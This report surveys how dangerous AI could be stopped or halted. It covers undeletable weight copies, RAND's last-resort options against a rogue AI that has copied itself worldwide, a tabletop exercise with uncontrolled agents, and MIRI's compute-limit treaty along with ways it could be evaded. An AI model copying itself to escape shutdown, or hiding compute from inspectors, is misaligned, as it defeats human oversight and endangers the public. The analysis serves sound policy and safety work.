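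In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) points out that a cluster of a few chips can run a trained frontier model. Stopping a model from running therefore requires searching many more places than stopping someone from training one.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) gives permission, free of charge, to anyone who obtains a copy. Moonshot could take down the official files, and a court could forbid further use, but neither would delete the copies on other people's drives. Even if a developer shares weights with only a few partners, Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of them made further copies.

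A developer that publishes nothing still ends up with many copies of its model. It trains a frontier model on many chips at once, with several copies of the weights in different places, and regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, lists 380 published checkpoints, including 68 for the largest model. If each of those 68 is as big as the model's final version, which is 758 gigabytes, together they take up about 50 terabytes. The smallest model's final weights take up 2.2 gigabytes and would fit on a phone.

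Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights "an unsolved problem", and argues that a company that deletes every copy of a dangerous model may have no way to prove this to a rival government. Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that no other disk has a copy. With plutonium, they can at least weigh the stock and look for a shortfall, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help, but somebody might still have extracted the weights through a side channel, such as the chips' power use or electromagnetic emissions. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief.

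Deleting a model can still help even if no one can prove it was deleted. A company that really deletes a model leaves fewer copies for thieves to steal and can't restart the model under commercial pressure. The lack of proof matters most when rivals distrust each other, because each may keep a model in case the other has kept one. Honest mistakes are also likely, as when OpenAI overlooked one version of the model family it was shutting down in July 2026.

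### When people depend on the system

The hardest AI system to switch off may be one that people depend on, even if everybody knows where it is. If a hospital uses AI to order drugs and plan treatment, an administrator can disconnect it in seconds, but patients may suffer if the staff no longer know how to do that work.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. If a hospital's AI has sent faulty orders to suppliers, and the suppliers' own software then acts on them, somebody still has to trace and cancel those orders after the AI is disconnected.

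They recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and rehearsals of the changeover. Engineers usually protect a service by running spare copies, which works well when a machine breaks. The fallback for a dangerous model needs to be independent of it, because spare copies would give the model more places to run. A hospital that switched from one copy of a faulty model to another would still have the same fault.

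Such preparation costs money every year and brings no visible benefit until an emergency, so organisations will be tempted to skip it. Barnett expects that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become more obvious to the public, even if the danger is greater. A government that waits for strong evidence may then have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and switching it off at the expense of the health service.

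People can avoid some of this delay by letting automatic limits act first. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system can stop in response to a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. This is sensible for a research test, where a false alarm wastes a few hours, but riskier for a hospital or a power grid, where an unnecessary shutdown can kill people.

### RAND's study of last resorts

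*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three ways to respond if a dangerous AI had copied itself around the world and narrower measures had failed. The United States might be able to carry out these responses alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed that the AI posed an imminent threat to humanity and the American government, and that it could keep functioning without people to maintain its machines, which no AI can do today.

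#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. The fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. Longer wires collect more energy. A slower part of the pulse can also badly damage power grids.

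An electromagnetic pulse would be used to destroy the computers that the AI runs on, but buildings would protect many of them. Metal siding without windows reduces the pulse's field to about a tenth of its strength, and Barnett notes that some data centres have special shielding. Many modern devices are also partly protected against static electricity. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

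The attack would also need many weapons. A single explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field is close to full strength over only about 100,000. Bigger bombs would barely help, because the field stops getting stronger above a certain size of explosion. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. On the same assumptions, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The attackers would also have to pause between explosions while the atmosphere recovered, and the AI could use that time to respond.

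An electromagnetic pulse would cripple the electricity, communications and computers that people need to survive and to fight whatever was left of the AI. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that such a pulse may not be viable. If people knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead.

#### A global internet shutdown

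Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no central off switch, but Vermeer describes three ways to disrupt most of it.

One option is to attack routing. Networks constantly send their neighbours lists of the addresses they can reach, using the Border Gateway Protocol. If the largest providers all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the American government would have to control almost all of these companies simultaneously, and many are abroad. Some networks would probably detect the change and reverse it automatically, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

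Another option is to attack the domain name system, which converts names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more practical approach. But many computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. More importantly, people use names because they can't remember the numbers, and an AI could store the numbers instead.

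People could also disconnect the internet physically. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer considers it impossible to disable all of them in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

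Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm, since banks, emergency services, traffic control, factories and armed forces all use it. The benefit would be limited even if the shutdown worked, because copies of the AI already installed on machines would keep running. Vermeer points out that people would then have to find and delete these copies without using the internet to organise the search. The Conficker Working Group had a similar result on a much smaller scale.

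#### AI against AI

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised software against the AI. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and waste their processing power, leaving less for the AI. It would need to break into computers and adapt as the AI fought back. Ideally it would also have a kill switch, but the AI might find and use it.

The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies of the dangerous system and delete them. It could use whole data centres, which would be a large advantage because the dangerous AI would probably have to gather computing power from many hijacked devices. But the hunter would have to be capable enough to beat an adaptive opponent while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible.

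Welchia, a worm released in 2003, was a much simpler attempt to use one program against another. It removed the Blaster worm from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix, but its traffic overloaded many networks. A hunter/killer AI could do far more damage if it went wrong, which is a serious risk if people can't reliably control advanced AI.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is relatively more likely to work than an internet shutdown or an electromagnetic pulse, but calls it highly speculative. If it behaved as intended, it would probably also cause less collateral harm. He suggests using it first, then shutting down the internet to prevent further spread, with the pulse as an absolute last resort. This order makes sense because the specialised AI needs the internet to reach its targets.

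He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and try to prevent such a spread. The analysis is preliminary, and one researcher based it on published work rather than experiments. It leaves out some of the more promising measures, such as cutting power to data centres, because they are local, although many governments acting together could use them in many places at once. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on a single dramatic action by one country, but weaker evidence that nothing would work.

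### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025, starting that spring, to see how officials might decide whether to use these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Vermeer co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of his study of last resorts.

Each session lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants, for a total of 50 across all sessions. Seven were current or former senior American officials, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

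In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

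The participants' choices in the first turn depended mainly on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruined the best response.

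Participants also looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The Hugging Face incident supports this approach, since the company locked the agents out without knowing whose they were.

Every group wanted to shut down selected machines and doubted that the government could do it. Participants didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which ones to unplug first or what harm unplugging them would cause. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the robots might be imported. Some participants wanted physical off switches built into such machines, since software switches might be compromised too, but others raised concerns about security and civil rights. Participants in two sessions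 disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy suspect machines, some of which might be needed for the recovery.

By the second turn, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The researchers had written a scenario in which the agents had already spread almost everywhere, so this isn't strong evidence about a real crisis. They also changed the scenario slightly between sessions. Four sessions are too few to show how often officials would make the right choice, and Smith and colleagues plan more runs before judging which policies work best.

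A small exercise is better at showing what experienced people would need and don't have. Groups with different backgrounds repeatedly asked for a way to identify the attacker quickly, a list of what to switch off, and a prepared way to talk to China. One group also noticed that the AI might have compromised the telephones and networks needed to coordinate a shutdown. Governments could work on all of these problems now, whether or not the scenario is realistic.

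### How the cost of stopping rises

Stopping an AI system gets harder as it spreads, partly because there are more copies to find. Suppose responders have a 99% chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of stopping every copy is then 90% if there are 10, 37% if there are 100, and about 0.004% if there are 1,000. A single surviving copy may be enough for the system to spread again. The odds are better if all the copies share a weak point, as WannaCry's did.

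Not knowing where copies of an AI are running can raise the cost of stopping them even more than the number of copies does. If people can't find the copies, they have to shut down every machine that might contain one. Stopping three copies at unknown locations in a country could therefore cost more than stopping 3,000 in a known data centre.

As the technology spreads, the case for stopping it also weakens, even though the danger grows. By the earlier inequality, an early shutdown that causes a loss of 1 unit and lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cause a loss of more than 20 units. If a late shutdown causes a loss of 100 units and lowers the probability by only one point, the catastrophe would have to cause a loss of more than 10,000 units. If, as Barnett warns, the point of no return has no clear markers, people may not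 notice when they move from the first situation to the second.

People should therefore be willing to use narrow switches on much weaker evidence than they would need for broad ones. If wrongly closing an account does 1 unit of harm, and letting an agent escape onto unknown machines does 1,000, then closing the account is worthwhile whenever the chance that it prevents an escape is above one in a thousand. Most such shutdowns would be false alarms, and companies would have to tolerate that. OpenAI's staff had far better evidence than this when they let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June 2026, and stopping it would have caused little more than a delay.

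## Studies of how AI development could be halted

A dangerous model is easiest to stop before anyone trains it. Once it exists, copies can run on a few chips almost anywhere, and its developer may be unable to prove it has deleted them. Plans for halting AI development therefore focus on training.

### Why the plans target training

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to Barnett. These studies measure computing power in H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even without cooling, and that much power use is hard to hide.

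AI chips come from very few suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use.

This picture dates from 2025, and the market has since widened somewhat. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, doubled in the third quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Huawei supplies chips within China, although a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

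A halt on large training runs would have to cover other owners of AI compute as well as the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates a halt. *An International Agreement*, written by MIRI researchers, contains a draft agreement that would ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, along with large steps towards it. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body would do the daily work. The agreement would have no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years. It thinks this could take decades.

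#### Limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, but below the bans | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Allowed without approval |

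For a run in the monitored range, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list.

Developers were already using more compute than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so it limits compute instead and leaves a margin for error. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

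#### Control of chips

Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. MIRI calculates that a cluster of this size would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, the threshold for the ban.

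Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

An appendix to the draft has a slower timetable. Authorities would begin monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. Smaller clusters could take up to two years. This contradicts the 120-day deadline but seems more realistic, since MIRI says that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. It also estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

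Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement. The Council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and then develop AI rapidly.

At registered sites, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips were doing. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matched the declaration. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow cables between chips could prevent large training runs while still allowing inference. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

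#### Limits on research

The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training across scattered sites, and the design of better AI chips. The ban on prohibited topics would also cover funding, teaching and publishing.

Officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. It admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that limits on compute would soon fail without such restrictions.

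#### Inspection and enforcement

Members would rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad. They could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The Council can order an inspection only if the United States and China both agree, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The Soviet Union's veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal what was at the site.

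Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that had never joined, and other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes are a poor precedent for attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, which might retaliate even if it had promised not to.

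Under MIRI's proposed agreement, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large computing clusters. MIRI acknowledges that such conditions are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences.

#### What would stay legal

People could keep using existing AI models. Companies could still develop narrow systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these exceed the training limit. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says most people wouldn't feel the effects of a ban, except that ChatGPT would change less often.

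This freedom depends on existing models being fairly harmless. In August 2025, MIRI judged that it wasn't obvious that just running them could speed up progress towards superintelligence much. That judgement is harder to defend in late 2026, when AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. By MIRI's reasoning, a model that could do much of the AI research would require controls on inference too, which would be considerably more intrusive.

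The limit on cluster size would provide some of that control, though not by design. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are too large for the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s. Running the full model quickly would require a registered cluster, but smaller or compressed models could still run outside the system.

### What exists and what engineers must build

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated 35 measures by how ready the technology was.

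| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technological obstacle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting compute limits, tracking key researchers |
| Medium: needs significant work | 12 | Gathering chips in declared sites, inspecting chip factories, defining banned research, protecting weights from theft |
| Low: no working prototype | 8 | Chips that report their location or limit their own use, monitoring of home computers, models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes |

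These judgements are preliminary and cover only the technology, so a "high" rating for inspecting data centres doesn't mean that any country would admit the inspectors. Governments could start counting chips and visiting large sites now, but they don't yet have reliable hardware for checking remotely what a chip is doing. A halt on training that began soon would therefore depend on people at the sites, and might mean switching off some chips doing harmless work.

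It is uncertain how long the missing hardware would take to develop. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that chips secure enough to resist covert tampering by a government would take two to five years, though less secure versions might be ready within months. MIRI's draft cites this estimate, and MIRI knew of no significant progress more than a year later.

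Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler measure, a global moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries can easily check whether a chip factory is operating, and nobody would have to distinguish training from inference. But the moratorium would not affect chips already in use, so it becomes less useful as the stock grows. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues expected AI compute to increase tenfold within two years.

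#### Independent work

The draft agreement, the readiness ratings and Barnett's study of lost options all come from MIRI, so they don't independently confirm one another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions about a "Compute Pause Button", but it took most of its eleven mechanisms from earlier MIRI work, and one of its authors belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group.

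In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to verify a slowdown inside AI companies. Each company would record every job its chips perform and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They conclude that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6% even if companies tried to evade them.

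An error of 6% might be acceptable for a slowdown, but not for a strict halt on large training runs. If a company had a million H100s and could hide 6% of their use, it would have 60,000 chips for secret work. At the speeds MIRI assumes, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three weeks. Verifying a halt therefore requires detecting small absolute amounts of compute, as well as measuring how a company divides its total.

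### How long a compute limit would last

The main weakness of a compute limit is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose that a dangerous model takes *C* operations to train today, that the limit is *M*, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. The model then slips under the limit after

log(*C* / *M*) / log(*r*) years

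The table uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a dangerous model, which is an assumption, and the limits in MIRI's draft.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Slips under the ban (10<sup>24</sup>) | Slips under monitoring (10<sup>22</sup>) | Equivalent cluster limit falls from 16 chips to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 1.5 years |
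| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 0.7 years |

The last column shows what happens if inspectors try to keep up with more efficient training. When training becomes three times as efficient, five chips can do roughly what 16 did before. To keep the same level of safety, inspectors would soon have to register single chips and eventually home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor home computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

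Estimates of how fast AI methods are becoming more efficient vary widely. MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate of threefold a year. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold. An online critic argued that one unusually high estimate depended mainly on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, that estimate exaggerates how fast the best methods are improving.

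The starting figure is also uncertain. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable 5, to have used more, perhaps 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The difference matters less than it may seem. At a threefold yearly fall, a dangerous model that took three times as much compute would stay above the limit for one extra year, and one that took a third as much would slip under it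 a year sooner.

The formula may make the limit look weaker than it is, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a method that improves efficiency fourfold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only 1.1-fold at 10<sup>20</sup>. A developer held to a low limit would gain less from such a method. But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

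MIRI insists on restricting research because efficiency gains would otherwise bring more capable models under its training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would stay above that limit for 20 years only if training efficiency improved by less than 26% a year. The lowest current estimate is 200% a year.

#### Lowering the limit or changing the measure

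Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators lower the compute limit as methods improve, by running a broad set of tests on new models and reducing the limit whenever one reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. This is better than a fixed limit, but regulators would be reacting to models that already exist. Each reduction would also bring additional clusters and harmless projects under control.

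Another option is to measure the result of training instead of the compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A more efficient training method produces a lower loss from the same compute, so developers couldn't use efficiency alone to get a better model past the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who preferred loss to compute for roughly this reason.

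Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which MIRI's compute limits do count. Rivals would also find it hard to verify each other's loss, since inspectors can estimate compute from chips and power use but would need access to the model to measure its loss.

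Neither kind of limit covers the extra ability gained by running a model for longer. The AI Security Institute found that, on 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, agents needed more compute to solve tasks that take people longer. A developer who couldn't train a better model could therefore still get more ability from an old one by using more compute to run it.

### Objections and replies

#### Secret sites

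A government might hide a data centre, which could be smaller than the ones companies use, because companies use tens of thousands of chips partly to finish training quickly. At the speeds MIRI assumes, about 3,200 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year while drawing only about 2.2 megawatts. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but is unsure about sites with 1,000.

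Advocates of a halt reply that a secret project would leave other traces. It would need builders, technicians, chip suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk, and extra chips for experiments and failed runs. MIRI suggests checking sales records and inspecting places with unusually high power use, such as aluminium smelters, in case somebody has converted them into data centres.

This reply is convincing about companies and criminals, but less so about a government that controls its own police and records. Barnett adds that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that armed forces may refuse to open their data centres. A halt on training could still delay a secret government project and make it smaller, but other countries might never be sure that no such project existed.

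#### Distributed training

Developers might spread a training run across many small clusters. Two hundred clusters of 16 H100s have as much computing power as the secret site above, and each would be small enough to escape registration. The draft treats clusters that work together as one, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice that the clusters were working together.

Ordinary internet links are much slower than those inside a data centre, which is currently a serious obstacle to distributed training. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Lower limits would affect more people, and a competent government might disguise the traffic. AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training, so slow links are probably becoming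 less of an obstacle.

#### Limits on research

A ban on publishing and teaching parts of computer science would interfere with academic freedom, and officials who interview researchers about their ideas could easily abuse that power. MIRI replies that governments already restrict some knowledge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even when private citizens produce it. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule violates free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule.

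Nuclear weapons research is also easier to separate from other work than AI research is. A better training method might help a hospital's narrow system as well as a frontier model, so officials would have to judge many borderline cases. If AI systems can do most of the research, watching a few thousand scientists would achieve much less, and officials would also have to monitor what the AI systems were working on.

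MIRI responds to the wider worry about state power by arguing that the alternative is worse. It expects that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a reason to accept some intrusion if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it, but it doesn't justify these particular powers. The powers would still need independent courts and narrow definitions, and the draft mostly leaves those to each country.

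#### A surge when the halt ends

If researchers and chipmakers kept working during a halt on large training runs, developers could jump ahead as soon as it ended. Lorica reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies could use the time under limits on pretraining to find better ways to train models.

If a halt lasted five years and efficiency improved threefold each year, a developer with the same chips could then train as if it had 243 times as much compute. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. If compute also grew that much during the halt, the combined increase would be more than 24,000-fold. Developers might then pass through several levels of capability in a single training run, with no chance to study the models in between.

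Most of this surge would come from activities the halt did not restrict. If restrictions on research held the yearly gain to 26%, efficiency would improve only about threefold in five years, and the cap on chip production would limit the rest of the surge. Authorities could also raise the training limit in steps. If they raised it tenfold a year, developers would need two years to go from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and inspectors could test the new models before each increase. MIRI imagines the halt ending with a single, globally monitored project rather than a return to competition.

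A collapse of the agreement would be harder to manage than a planned ending, because nobody would enforce the steps. A country with 100,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than three hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 12 days. MIRI considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might extend this to a decade or more, but decided that the benefits of existing AI were worth keeping. Its draft therefore makes a halt on training less disruptive but easier to break.

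### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they wanted to. It describes 15 ways this could happen, in four groups, and rates how easily people could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Too many untracked chips; untracked production of new chips | Ways to evade chip monitoring |
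| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new approaches, including longer running times | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread without people | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

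All five entries that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. People can confiscate chips and replace governments, but they can't make everyone forget a better training method or recover every copy of a file. Four of the six entries rated difficult to reverse concern chips and research, which governments can influence now. Barnett rates only how hard each development would be to reverse, not how likely it is.

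The pathways also make one another worse. If limits on research fail, efficiency improves faster, so fewer untracked chips are needed to train a dangerous model. If a country refuses inspections, its rivals can't tell how many untracked chips it has, and they may decide to keep secret chips of their own.

Barnett argues that governments should act before they can identify a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a new model will be able to do. He therefore recommends preparing for a halt on training without starting one. Governments would locate existing chips, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, fund research on monitoring, and require companies to report what their models can do. Small customers would rent computing power remotely instead of buying chips, which would keep most chips in a few large sites.

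These steps keep the option of a halt open, so they make sense even for people who think a halt is probably unnecessary. But a government can't work out how much to spend on staying clear of a threshold if nobody knows where it is, and the same argument could justify almost any precaution.

The preparations also have drawbacks. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they can securely report their location. That would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but whoever controlled the system might also be able to switch off a rival's hospitals or power stations. Countries are unlikely to buy such chips unless they have a say in who can disable them. Counting chips and reporting capabilities carry much less of this risk, so governments could start with those while engineers and diplomats work on the rest.

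## Political attempts to slow or stop AI, and public opinion

Governments could already take some steps towards halting AI development, but few have tried. The usual explanation is that a company or country that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

### The race objection

Suppose two sides, A and B, must each decide whether to halt AI development or continue. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better. If both halt, each gets 3. If both continue, they spend heavily without gaining a lead, and each gets 1. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If either or both continue, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves each side with −6.

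| What the two sides do | Payoffs to A and B if *p* is 0 | Payoffs to A and B if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| A halts, B continues | 0 and 4 | −1.2 and 2 |
| A continues, B halts | 4 and 0 | 2 and −1.2 |
| Both continue | 1 and 1 | −0.4 and −0.4 |

When there is no risk, A should continue whatever B does, because continuing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B halts, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so they both continue and get 1 each, although each would prefer the 3 they would get by both halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI race. A promise to halt is worth little unless somebody can punish whoever breaks it.

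At a risk of 20%, racing alone is worth only 2, so A would rather halt if B does too. A continues only out of fear that B will. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *t* is the chance that B halts, as A sees it, then A should halt when

*t* > (1 − *p*) / (9*p*)

If *p* is 20%, A needs to be at least 44% confident in B. If *p* is 50%, 11% confidence is enough. If *p* is 10% or less, even complete confidence in B is not enough.

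Inspections can raise *t*, and evidence of danger lowers the trust that A needs. But both sides have to believe the evidence, because one sceptical government can keep the race going. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 2%, B will continue regardless, and A will continue because it knows B will.

Which version describes the real race depends on what each side would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped. Nobody has yet been in that position, so the question is harder to answer than people on either side tend to assume. Some executives say they would welcome a joint slowdown, but both sides prefer a joint halt to a joint race in both versions. Refusing to stop alone would also be sensible in either version, so it doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic dropped a binding safety pledge early in 2026, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Jared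 Kaplan, its chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

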